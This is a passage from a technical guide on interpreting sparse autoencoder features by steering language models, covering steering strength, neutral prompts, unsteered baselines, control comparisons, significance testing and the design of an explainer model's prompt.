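The search can fail because it assumes that a higher clamp value always gives a higher KL. Paulo and colleagues found that this isn't always true, and for some features their search ended outside the 10% margin. The experimenter should limit the number of steps and record the KL actually reached. Checking the KL for each prompt is also useful, because an average of 0.5 could come from nine prompts at 0.1 and one at 4.1, in which case the feature barely affects most of the text.

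The prompts used to search for a clamp value should resemble the ones used to generate the text. Paulo and colleagues calibrated on passages cut off at the first token where the feature activates, which suited their experiment. A clamp value found that way could be too weak or too strong when the prompt is "I think".

### What one next token leaves out

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured KL divergence only on the next token after each prompt, although the steered texts were up to 25 tokens long. This keeps the search for a strength short, but it calibrates the strength only for the first token of the continuation.

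A feature that affects how sentences end may do almost nothing to the token after "I think", so the search keeps raising the clamp value until something changes there. The feature is then far too strong by the time the model reaches the end of a sentence. A feature that mainly affects the opening word of a reply reaches the target at a low clamp value, and the rest of the text looks unsteered. An experimenter could wrongly conclude from either result that the feature has no clear meaning.

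Divergence also adds up across tokens. At an average of 0.5 per token, the total is 12.5 for a 25-token continuation and 50 for a 100-token one. Two features with the same divergence at the first token can have very different totals by the end of a paragraph.

A better measurement would take a few continuations from the unsteered baseline, run the steered model over them, and average the KL across all positions. Five continuations of 25 tokens add 125 tokens per clamp value, or 750 for a search with six values. This still doesn't measure how the model reacts to its own steered sentences. KL also doesn't show which tokens gained probability, so a feature that promotes complaints can have the same KL as one that promotes stray punctuation.

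### Anthropic's 2024 sweep and later practice

Anthropic's October 2024 study is the best-known early attempt to find a safe range. The researchers took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias and politics, and steered each one at nine factors from −20 to 20. They measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy stayed fairly steady between about −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions.

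In an example from *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At a steering factor of 0, the model gave several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". At 5, it used "she" and added a comment on nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it wrote instead about the shortage of men in elementary teaching, in increasingly broken English. Someone labelling the feature from the output at 12 alone might have called it "teaching".

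The shared range may not hold for other models or layers, because all 29 features came from one SAE at one layer of one model. The range also marks where the model can still answer exam questions, whereas labelling needs readable text that shows the feature's effect. A feature might have no visible effect on open-ended text at a strength of 5, or it might still produce readable text at 8 despite a fall in accuracy.

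O'Brien and colleagues found a much narrower range of useful strengths in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They clamped a feature that makes the model refuse requests, and in early trials the text mostly began to change only above a clamp value of 10. In the full tests, a clamp of 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark from 58% to 91% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.8% to 58.6%. At 12, accuracy fell to 36.0%. A standard setting taken from another model could easily have fallen outside this range.

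Later researchers mostly adapt the strength to the case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues tune it for each feature, and Feldman and colleagues scale it at each token. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), which steers models to work better in particular languages, uses validation data to pick a separate strength for each language. Danilov and colleagues still use one rule for everything, as do Jedryszek and Crook.

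### Using several strengths per feature

Even a well-calibrated strength may not make a feature's effect visible, so it is better to generate text at two or three strengths. Targets of 0.25 and 0.5 are a sensible start. If neither visibly changes the text, the experimenter can try 1, though more of the text will probably be unusable.

The main benefit of using several strengths is that the texts can be compared. A theme that is faint at 0.25 and obvious at 0.5 probably comes from the feature. One that appears only at the highest setting may be a by-product of amplifying the feature too much, since labels can change with strength. Danilov and colleagues saw a similar problem when they measured how far steering moved the model's internal state between the Assistant and a role. They used gentler strengths there, a quarter and a half of the typical peak, and one feature's effect was so uneven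 across the two that they found it hard to interpret, which they would not have noticed with a single strength.

They used only one magnitude in their main experiment because varying it would have made the texts much harder to judge. That is a fair concern with 72 texts per feature. A smaller design can split its texts between strengths instead of generating a full set at each. Feature 20,518 would get ten texts at a clamp of 20 and ten at 27.5, for the same 2,000 tokens as before. The explainer should receive the texts in separate groups, each marked with its strength.

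The drawback is that if one of the strengths turns out to be useless, only ten texts are left as evidence instead of twenty. This is usually acceptable, because twenty texts at a bad strength provide no evidence. Along with each label, the experimenter should record the clamp value, the KL it reached, and the token positions steered, since nobody else can reproduce the text behind the label without them.

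## Choosing prompts and comparing with unsteered text

After choosing a steering strength, the experimenter needs prompts for the model to continue and unsteered text to compare the results with. Steered continuations can share a trait because of the feature, the prompt, or the model's usual style. An explainer that reads only the steered texts can't tell these causes apart.

### What makes a prompt neutral

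A neutral prompt leaves the topic open. Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 such prompts for *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* and collected 256,000 continuations from 16 language models. They kept the prompts short and left out names and subject-specific words. Their six styles included chatty openings ("Actually,"), rhetorical questions ("Shall we explore something?"), the start of an article ("This article presents,") and bare punctuation.

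No prompt is neutral in every respect. "I think" invites an opinion, "Last night" invites a story in the past tense, and "This article presents," invites an abstract. Kwon and Zou found that the mix of topics shifted somewhat with the style of the prompt. An empty prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the model then writes whatever tends to come at the start of a document. (For a model that also takes pictures, the counterpart is a blank image, which comes up in the section on comparing labels.)

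A chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, also influences the generated text. When Kwon and Zou put a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." inside one, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted to think through. Twenty such replies would all be polite and inquisitive, whichever feature the experimenter had amplified.

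Templates work better with a complete instruction. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) had a language model write 100 instructions of about three to five words, such as "Describe a place." and "Tell a story.", and used them for both steered and unsteered text. A list like this still needs checking by hand. One of the instructions, "Explain what went wrong.", would be a poor prompt for feature 20,518, the invented feature that promotes complaints, because the unsteered model would probably complain too.

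Labels meant for steering a chat model in conversation should come from text generated inside the chat template. A base model has had no chat training, so bare openings are the natural choice.

### How one prompt gets into the label

Suppose the experimenter amplifies feature 20,518 with only the prompt "Last night". The model writes about a takeaway that arrived cold, a hotel shower that wouldn't turn off and a television that stopped working during the match. The explainer labels the feature "stories about evenings that went wrong". Only the part about things going wrong comes from the feature, since the prompt itself leads the model to tell stories about evenings.

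Comparing steered text with unsteered text from the same prompt helps the explainer separate the feature's effect from what the prompt contributes by itself. Both texts are full of evenings, so the explainer can drop evenings from the label. Other prompts are needed to show how widely the feature's effect applies. The same feature produces a broken zip after "I think" and a faulty batch of sensors after "This article presents,". Without texts from both prompts, the explainer has no basis for choosing "faulty goods" over "domestic mishaps".

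Another option is to use prompts with specific but unrelated topics. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, steered models on 20 fixed chat requests, one of which asks for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. In one model, steering turned the joke into something about a cosy cat coffee. The request doesn't mention cats, so they must have come from either the steering or the model's usual output, and comparing with the unsteered answer to the same request can show which. The drawback is that a specific request limits how much the feature can change the text. A weak feature that would affect the text after "I think" may have no visible effect on a joke about a barista.

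### Building a varied set

A varied set mixes prompts that lead to different kinds of text, so that the influence of any one kind of prompt can't become the common theme. Twelve prompts, three of each kind below, are enough to start with.

| Kind of prompt | Examples | What it tends to bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Bare openings | "I think", "Last night", "Actually," | opinions, anecdotes, chat |
| Genre openings | "This article presents,", "Dear", "Chapter One" | abstracts, letters, fiction |
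| Questions | "Shall we explore something?", "What happened next?", "Why does it matter?" | replies and explanations |
| Instructions | "Describe a place.", "Explain a change.", "Tell a story." | description, exposition, narrative |

Using every topic in every genre helps separate the effects of topic and genre. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) combined 90 topics with five wordings and two genres, which gave 450 stories and 450 explanations. Each topic was requested equally often in both genres, so any difference between the two sets can't come from the topics. A smaller version with six topics and two genres needs 12 prompts and would show whether a feature acts only in stories.

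The budget for each feature is limited, so more prompts means fewer samples from each. Let *P* be the number of prompts and *S* the number of samples per prompt. The share of texts showing a theme is an estimate with variance

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{PS},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the theme's frequency differs between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ how much texts from the same prompt differ. Repeating a prompt shrinks only the second term. Suppose the theme appears in 90% of texts on half of all prompts and in 10% on the other half, so that $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.16 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.09. With 12 texts, the standard error is 14 percentage points for 12 prompts used once, 22 points for four prompts used three times, and 41 points for one prompt used 12 times.

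Using more prompts is therefore a better default than generating several texts from each one. Repeats still help distinguish a feature that always works on half the prompts from one that works half the time on all of them, because the two look the same with a single text per prompt. If a theme shows up in about half the texts, the experimenter can generate more texts from the same prompts.

Studies differ in how many prompts they use and how many texts they generate from each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated 12 texts per feature from three prompts, while Jedryszek and Crook generated one steered text from each of three prompts. Danilov and colleagues drew three samples per prompt in each steering direction. Minder and colleagues gave the reader one answer to each of 20 prompts. Three prompts are too few for writing a label, because two of them can easily share a genre.

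The total number of texts also matters. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, steered a model with vectors for 334 known concepts and asked a judge to pick the right concept from ten candidates. The judge's accuracy rose as it saw more steered texts, reaching 85.6% with eight. With eight ordinary texts about the concept it reached 99.4%, so most of the errors came from the steered text rather than the judge. The vectors were built from contrasting texts, and such vectors are usually cleaner than an arbitrary SAE feature. Choosing among ten candidates is also easier than writing a label from scratch, so eight texts is probably a minimum for labelling features.

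### Temperature and length

The temperature *T* controls how random the sampling is. The model divides each token's score by *T* before turning the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so repeating a prompt gives the same text. Kwon and Zou used 1.0, and Jedryszek and Crook used 0.7.

The temperature also changes how strong the steering is. If amplifying a feature raises one token's score by 1 relative to another's, the odds of sampling the first rather than the second rise by a factor of $e^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$, which is about 2.7 at 1.0 and about 4.2 at 0.7. An experimenter who sets the clamp value from the KL divergence at 1.0 and then samples at 0.7 will get stronger steering than planned. The simplest approach is to do both at the same temperature.

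Both studies also sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This keeps out stray tokens, but it hides the effect of a feature that raises a token from very unlikely to somewhat unlikely. At low steering strengths, it is worth generating a few texts without this limit.

The right length for a generated text depends on the feature's effect. A subject usually shows within 25 tokens, but a change in how an answer is organised may need 100 or more. Very long texts bring in problems unrelated to the feature, such as repetition. In Kwon and Zou's unsteered samples, the repetitive stretches began on average about 3,000 characters into the text for the DeepSeek models and after more than 6,000 for GPT-OSS and Qwen. A text of 100 tokens is a few hundred characters long, so it usually ends well before that.

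### Features whose effect depends on the context

Neutral prompts may not reveal what a feature does if its effect depends on the context, as some features' effects do. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a name from earlier in a document promotes different tokens in different documents. A neutral prompt such as "I think" contains no name to copy, so amplifying the feature might do nothing, or might make the model repeat its own words. An experimenter who set the repetitive texts aside as broken would have no evidence of what the feature does.

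Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how often effects vary in this way. They studied three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature they did the following:

1. They collected up to 64 contexts in which the feature was active.
2. In each context they ran the rest of the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once intact and once with the feature set to zero. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so it doesn't distort the comparison.
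3. They subtracted one set of next-token scores from the other. This gave a list of changes, **Δ**, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary.
4. They compared the directions of these lists across contexts, ignoring their sizes.

The main measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the *n* contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i,\boldsymbol{\Delta}_k)$$

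If removing the feature always shifts the same tokens in the same proportions, *C* is 1. If removing it lowers only "apple" in one context and only "car" in another, the cosine for that pair of contexts is 0. When a feature failed this test, Hoang and colleagues looked for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions, a few clusters, or changes confined to a few dimensions.

They applied the measure to two groups of features. The "value-like" features came from a test of factual knowledge about which country a city is in. The "pointer-like" features were active in nearly every example of tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating into a language set by the examples. (They treat translation as a mixed case, since it also needs vocabulary the model already knows.)

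A single consistent direction was rare in both groups. Of the 10,632 value-like features with at least eight usable contexts, 25 had one. About 2,000 more had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions. Of the 239 pointer-like features, three had a single direction and three had a low-dimensional pattern. The other 233 were diffuse or fitted none of the categories.

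The pointer-like features still affected the model's performance. Removing nine of them together, all from one SAE, reduced accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4% on examples the intact model had answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at about 94%.

These results come from next-token scores after removing a feature, so they don't directly measure its effect on text written while it is amplified. The measure can also treat effects as different when a reader would see the same concept in both. If a France feature promotes "Paris" in one context and "French" in another, the scores change in different directions, but an explainer would find France in both texts. All the features come from one layer of one small model. A handful of prompts may show only a small part of what a feature does, but these results don't establish that only 25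 features in 10,000 can have a steered-text label.

When neutral prompts show no effect, the experimenter should try prompts containing material the feature could affect, such as a short list to continue, a passage with names in it, some code, or openings cut from text that activates the feature. These prompts are not neutral, so the texts generated from them belong in a separate set with its own unsteered baseline. If a theme appears only in that set, the label should include the condition, for example "repeats a name given earlier" instead of "names".

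### The unsteered baseline

The unsteered baseline has to use the same prompts, sampling settings, length limit, chat template and trimming as the steered texts. Some models continue past the end of their answer and start a new exchange, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* cuts each text at the point where that happens. If the experimenter trimmed only the steered texts, the leftover exchanges in the baseline would look like something the feature had suppressed.

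Even on neutral prompts, models tend to write about certain topics. Kwon and Zou found that 27.1% of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, were about programming and 24.6% about mathematics. A set of 12 such texts would contain about six technical ones without any steering, so an explainer without a baseline could label many features "technical problem-solving". The Llama models wrote literature more than anything else, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The baseline therefore has to come from the model under study. Otherwise, the explainer could mistake a topic that the model often writes about unsteered for a feature's effect.

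The baseline also needs enough texts to show the rarer patterns in unsteered text. Religious content made up 4.6% of the DeepSeek texts. The chance that a sample of *n* texts contains none of it is $0.954^n$, which is 57% for 12 texts, 18% for 36 and under 1% for 100. If a few steered texts happened to mention scripture, that would often look new compared with a baseline of only 12 texts.

A large baseline adds little computation because every feature steered on the same prompts can share it. One hundred texts of 100 tokens each total 10,000 tokens, fewer than the steered texts for two features in Danilov and colleagues' design. The explainer can read a sample of them, and the experimenter can use the rest for counting. But a gap in a shared baseline affects every label. If the baseline happens to contain no recipes, recipes will look like a steering effect for any feature whose steered texts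 include a couple.

Some unsteered texts will be broken. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* reports that base models with no intervention produced loops or nearly empty output on 2.1% of prompts for Gemma and 8.1% for Llama. Broken unsteered texts should be counted in the baseline, because only breakage above the baseline rate can be attributed to steering.

### Comparing features instead of texts

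Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, compared steered with unsteered text without using an explainer. They generated continuations from openings such as "Last night" with and without a steering vector, then ran the finished texts back through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which SAE features were active. The effect of the vector is the difference between the two averages:

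$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations of all 16,384 features, averaged over every position in every text. If a feature averages 0.2 in the unsteered texts and 1.2 in the steered ones, its entry in **y** is 1.0. Chalnev and colleagues did this for every feature in the SAE, using 896 32-token continuations per feature.

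One feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which makes sense because a year often follows a day and a month. The features that increased included ones for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year, but the month feature itself was not among the ten largest increases. Similarly, steering with a feature active on "say" increased one active on "hello". Chalnev and colleagues picked the month example by hand, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

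The month example also shows that a large difference from the baseline can be uninformative. The largest increase, more than three times the next one, was in a feature that has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. Someone reading a list of the largest increases has to skip features that are active on a large share of tokens and trust the descriptions of the rest, which are usually based on text that activates those features.

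The method uses far more text than an explainer does, at 28,672 steered tokens per feature and about 470 million for the whole SAE. But it gives a number for every feature and doesn't depend on an explainer identifying the theme. It works best for subjects and word choices, because an effect on how a text is organised may not correspond to any one feature.

### Three further comparisons

Almost any strong intervention will make text differ from the unsteered baseline, so comparing with that baseline can't show whether a change is particular to one feature. The experimenter also needs to compare with text steered in other ways.

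Steering with the opposite sign as well helps to identify the quality that the feature changes. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) steered the opening "I want to know" with a direction for positive emotion. At a positive strength, the model continued with "how successful I am in my life". At a negative strength of the same size, it produced a question about how "crap" was supposed to be a good thing. From the positive text alone, an explainer might suggest "success" or "personal ambition". The two texts together make emotional tone a more likely label, although one text at each strength is weak evidence.

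Positive and negative steering don't always have opposite effects. Danilov and colleagues told their explainer not to assume that negative steering means less of something. If a theme appears at both signs, it may be a side effect of steering the model that far in either direction. It may also be a real effect of the feature, as when a feature for formality makes text stiff at one sign and slangy at the other.

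Steering another feature from the same SAE to the same KL divergence shows what steering does in general. If amplifying five unrelated features also makes the text more emotional, "emotional language" is a bad label for the target feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels this way, showing a judge texts from the target feature and from two randomly chosen features, but no unsteered texts. This was sensible, because a judge could tell steered text from unsteered text merely because it looked odd.

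**A random direction** of equal length shows whether the feature's direction does more than any vector of that size. This comparison can be too easy to pass because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a random vector may lie mostly in directions that barely affect the later layers. For one experiment, they instead used the difference between the model's activity at two random tokens in chat data, which probably lies among the directions the model uses. At high strengths the problem is the reverse, since random directions can also damage text or change it consistently.

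A random direction with the same length as the feature can have a larger or smaller effect on the output, so it is better to run the random direction twice, once scaled to match the feature's length and once scaled to match its KL divergence. The first run tests whether the feature has an unusually large effect for its length. The second tests whether the feature changes the text in a different way from a random direction when the two effects are the same size.

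| Comparison | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered text | the prompts and the model's habits | changes that any steering would cause |
| Opposite sign | side effects of pushing in either direction | features that act at one sign only |
| Another feature, same KL | changes common to steering with features | themes that the two features share |
| Random direction | changes that any added vector would cause | a random vector with almost no effect |

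The first and third rows are worth the effort for every label. Texts from other features usually need no extra generation, because the experimenter is labelling those features too. Negative steering doubles the number of texts per feature, so it makes sense to reserve it for features with unclear labels. The same few dozen random directions can be used for all the features in a layer.

### Steering with the effect of finetuning

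Minder and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn something useful from paired steered and unsteered text. They started with 33 models that had been finetuned towards something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice or a love of cats. They ran each model and its original version over 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two residual streams at each of the first five tokens. They then added that difference to the finetuned model while it answered the 20 chat requests. They used a search to find the largest steering strength at which the answers stayed coherent.

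The steered answers resembled the finetuning data much more closely than the unsteered answers did. When steered, the model trained on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke about a barista with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". The unsteered control is needed because a finetuned model might talk about cakes without steering.

The researchers gave the evidence to an agent, a language model that could question the models, and asked it to work out what the finetuning had been for. The agent received one steered and one unsteered answer to each request, along with lists of tokens derived from the same differences. It identified the broad aim for 82% of the models without asking any questions, and for 91% with five questions. Agents that received only ordinary answers to the same requests did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The relative gap was wider for details, where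 the agent with five questions earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for agents with only ordinary answers and 50 questions.

The agent also saw the token lists, so the result doesn't show how much the steered text contributed. The directions were also unusually easy to interpret. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the finetuning data, none of the agents identified the aim reliably. An average SAE feature is probably closer to this harder case. Pairing each steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same request is still a good format to copy, because the reader can see what changed without guessing what the model would have written without steering.

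### When a difference counts as evidence

Suppose an experimenter amplifies another invented feature, number 3,117, once on each of 12 prompts. The weather comes up in 9 of the 12 steered texts and in 2 of 12 unsteered ones. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if steering made no difference. In that case the 11 texts about the weather would be scattered at random over the two sets. The one-sided *p*-value is the share of all possible arrangements that put 9 or more of them in the steered set:

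$$p=\frac{\binom{12}{9}\binom{12}{2}+\binom{12}{10}\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{11}\binom{12}{0}}{\binom{24}{11}}=\frac{15{,}324}{2{,}496{,}144}\approx 0.006$$

This is good evidence that steering had an effect, if only one feature was tested and the weather was chosen as the theme before anyone read the texts. The test treats the texts as independent, which is reasonable here because each prompt appears once in each set. If each set came from four prompts sampled three times each, the test would overstate the evidence. The 9 texts might then all come from three prompts, which would make them only three independent successes.

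A *p*-value this low is much weaker evidence when thousands of features are tested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied 4,160 features from Gemma-2. If none of them had an effect, up to 26 would reach this *p*-value by chance. That many false positives would be tolerable in a catalogue if 1,000 features passed, but if only 40 passed, more than half of them could be accidents.

The strictest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features, which gives about 0.000012. With 12 texts in each set, only three results pass: 12 against 0, 11 against 0, and 12 against 1. A result of 9 against 2 fails, but the same proportions in sets of 36, 27 against 6, give a *p*-value of about 0.0000006. De Schamphelaere and colleagues corrected their comparisons between methods with Holm's procedure, which is slightly less strict because it applies the full correction only to the smallest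 *p*-value and relaxes the threshold step by step for the rest.

Choosing the theme after reading the texts causes a similar problem, even in a study of one feature. The explainer could have proposed food, travel, regret, the second person or dozens of other themes. If there are 50 candidates and each has a 0.6% chance of showing such a gap by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. The explainer will tend to pick that theme, because its task is to find whatever differs most between the two sets. The 27% figure assumes that the themes are independent. Nobody knows how many themes an explainer in effect considers, but it is certainly more than one.

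The experimenter can avoid this by using the first 24 texts only to propose "weather", then generating new steered and unsteered texts on prompts that the explainer hasn't seen. A judge that doesn't know which texts are steered counts how many of the new ones contain the theme. If the weather again appears in 9 of 12 steered texts and 2 of 12 unsteered ones, the *p*-value of 0.006 is valid for that feature. A score that subtracts the unsteered rate, as described in the section on testing, needs new texts for the same reason.

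## Asking a language model to name the common theme

The explainer receives the steered texts and the unsteered baseline and has to say how they differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines this task for any two sets of texts. It treats a description as a way of comparing two texts, one from each set: which of them does "complains about a purchase" fit better? Let $x_1$ be a random steered text and $x_0$ a random unsteered one, and let $h(x_1,x_0)$ be 1 if people think the description fits $x_1$ better and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of the description is then

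$$\mathrm{CA}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[h(x_1,x_0)\right].$$

Suppose 90% of the steered texts and 20% of the unsteered ones contain a complaint. A reader shown one text of each kind picks the one with a complaint as the steered text, and guesses if both or neither contain one. The reader's accuracy is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.2)/2, or 0.85. The label "written in English" fits every text in both sets, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. An explainer asked only what the steered texts have in common could still give that label.

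Danilov and colleagues published the full prompt for their explainer, steerinterp, and checked its output against human readers, so it is a good case to examine in detail.

### What steerinterp reads and returns

For each of the 12 prompts, Steerinterp, the Qwen-3.7 Max explainer, reads three unsteered texts, three with the feature suppressed and three with it amplified. The three texts in each set differ only in sampling. Text t0 uses temperature 0, while t1 and t2 use temperature 1 with different random seeds. Danilov and colleagues wanted effects to hold at both temperatures, because text at temperature 0 is reproducible, and an effect that also appears at temperature 1 doesn't depend on always picking the most likely token.

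The steered texts fall into six groups of 12, one for each combination of setting (Assistant, role-play or story) and steering direction. The system prompt sets out three steps:

1. Find the single most coherent change across all six groups. Describe what amplifying the feature does and what suppressing it does.
2. In each group, list the texts that clearly show this change compared with the unsteered answers to the same prompt. List broken texts separately, and leave out texts with little or no change.
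3. Write a note on each group with a short quotation, saying how the change appears there or what happens instead.

The explainer also gives an overall verdict of causal, weak, only broken text, or none. The researchers instruct it to prioritize precision and avoid wishful thinking. It lists texts by number but doesn't count them, because the researchers do that themselves.

Danilov and colleagues arrived at the demand for a single change by trial and error. Without it, steerinterp interpreted each group separately and gave each a different effect. The final prompt therefore states without qualification that a feature does one coherent thing. The researchers don't believe this of every feature, and they let the explainer leave groups empty, but the statement is still a strong hint to the explainer that there is something to find.

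The retention rule (10 or more marked texts in at least two groups) also guards against odd prompts. Each prompt supplies only three texts to a group, so 10 marks require at least one from every prompt. The researchers assign the final labels by hand from steerinterp's report. They also read the steered texts for the classes of feature that matter to their conclusions.

### Agreement with human readers

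Danilov and colleagues checked steerinterp's marks on a random sample of 25 labelled features. From each feature they took up to five texts that steerinterp had marked as showing the effect and up to five that it had not, 191 texts in all. A human annotator saw the unsteered text, the steered text and steerinterp's note on the group, but not whether steerinterp had marked the text.

The researchers weighted the results to represent a randomly drawn text. The annotator saw the effect in 90% of the texts that steerinterp had marked, and steerinterp had marked 98% of the texts in which the annotator saw it. Overall, steerinterp matched the annotator on 92% of texts, about as often as a second annotator did. The two annotators agreed on 93% of the texts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85.

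This is good evidence that the marks fit the descriptions, but much weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, because the annotators could see steerinterp's note and only had to decide whether each text matched it. A harder test would have people describe the change before they see the note. All 25 features had also passed the retention rule, and the marks are probably less reliable for features with less clear effects.

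Even a 10% error rate matters near the threshold. If each mark has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only 35% of groups with exactly 10 marks will have every mark right.

### How often chance satisfies the rule

Suppose the model has a habit, such as ending on a question, that appears in half of all its texts whether or not anyone steers it. If the explainer mistakes this habit for the feature's effect, a group of 12 passes with probability

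$$p=\frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}}=\frac{79}{4096}\approx 0.019.$$

A feature needs at least two such groups out of six, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^6-6p(1-p)^5\approx 0.0053.$$

In a dictionary of 16,384 features that do nothing, about 87 would pass. About 345 would pass if the dictionary had about 65,000 such features, the size of one that Danilov and colleagues used. These numbers depend heavily on how common the habit is.

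| Share of texts with the habit | Chance that a group passes | Chance that a feature passes | Expected passes in 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | 0.00006% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 87 |
| 60% | 8.3% | 8.3% | about 1,360 |
| 70% | 25% | 47% | about 7,750 |
| 80% | 56% | 94% | about 15,300 |

The retention rule counts only steered texts, so only the explainer's own comparison with the baseline can rule out a pattern that is also very common in unsteered text. It would be safer to have the explainer mark the unsteered texts too, and to require that the pattern appear sufficiently more often in the steered ones.

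The calculation treats all 72 texts as independent, but the three texts from one prompt tend to resemble one another. In the extreme case, all three show the habit or none does. A group then passes only if the texts from all four prompts show it, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The chance for a feature rises to about 0.049, or roughly 810 features in 16,384.

Choosing the effect after reading the texts also raises these figures, as in the weather example. If steerinterp can pick from, say, 20 independent habits, each present in half the texts, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. If the texts from each prompt also match, the chance is about 64%.

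Many of the random directions described in the section on strength also passed this rule. Some of those passes reflect real changes, since adding a large vector does change the text. One way to separate the explainer's errors from real changes is to give it unsteered texts and tell it they are steered. Any feature it reports is then a false positive. The mislabelled texts should all use temperature 1 and new seeds. Any generated at temperature 0 would be identical to the baseline, leaving at most eight texts in each group that could differ, so no group could reach 10.

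A stricter rule would also let fewer features through by chance, but it would exclude features that act only in some conditions. Danilov and colleagues put a feature in one of their four main classes only if its effect is consistent in at least four of the six groups. Even with matching texts from each prompt, only about three features in 16,384 would meet that threshold by chance. However, a feature that has an effect only when amplified can be consistent in at most three groups, and one that acts only in stories can be consistent in at most two. For a catalogue of steered-text labels, it is better to keep the looser rule and test the features that pass it on new text.

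### Choices in the explainer's prompt

**Labelled or blinded sets.** The prompt for steerinterp identifies the steered texts and the direction of steering, which makes it easy to compare each text with its baseline but also suggests to the explainer that there is a change to find. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) calls its two sets "Model 1" and "Model 2" instead. For steered text, the experimenter can call the sets A and B, assign the names at random for each feature, and still pair the texts by prompt. This blinding is imperfect because strongly steered text often looks odd, but it lets the experimenter include pairs of unsteered sets as a check.

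If an explainer lists the texts that support its label, people can check whether each one does. Danilov and colleagues could measure steerinterp's precision only because it had marked individual texts. It also helps to ask for short quotations, because a program can search for each one in the text it is attributed to.

The explainer needs an explicit way to report that the sets don't differ. The steerinterp prompt allows "no clear effect", but only after a statement that every feature does one thing. It would be better to tell the explainer at the start that the sets may not differ.

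Asking for one theme stops the explainer from making up a different explanation for each group of texts, but it can hide a second real effect. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) showed GPT-3 different random samples from two collections of text until it had proposed 60 differences, then used a second model to filter them. Many of the proposals were true of the first collection no more often than of the second. For a feature, asking for two or three themes is a reasonable compromise, provided that each comes with a list of the texts it describes.

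*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* uses an instruction that favours differences in content and meaning over differences in style or formatting. Copying that instruction would be a mistake here because about a third of the features that Danilov and colleagues kept change the tone of the text or make it more vivid, and an explainer that plays down style could miss them. Asking the explainer to classify each difference as content, style or layout separates the three kinds without discarding any.

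### A short prompt and an invented result

The prompt below puts these choices together for 12 steered and 12 unsteered texts.

> You will read two sets of texts, A and B. Texts with the same number began from the same prompt. The sets may not differ. Describe up to two differences, the clearest first, in at most 12 words each. For each difference, say which set shows it more and whether it concerns content, style or layout. Then list every text in either set that shows it, and quote up to eight words from two of them. Ignore anything the prompt asked for. Choose the narrowest description that covers the texts you list. List any unreadable texts, but don't use them as evidence. Include a difference only if it appears in at least half the texts of at least one set. If none qualifies, answer "no common theme", which is an acceptable answer.

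For feature 20,518, the invented feature that promotes complaints, set B happens to be the steered one. The explainer returns:

> Complaints about goods that arrived faulty or soon broke are more common in B. This is a pattern of content, found in B1, B2, B3, B5, B6, B8, B9, B10, B12 and A7, for example "the zip came loose on the first day" (B1) and "arrived with a crack down one side" (B2). Sentences that begin with "But" are also more common in B. This is a pattern of style, found in B1, B3, B5, B6, B9, B10, A2, A4, A8 and A11, for example "But the lid never fitted" (B3) and "But nobody had told my cousin" (A4). B11 is too broken to read.

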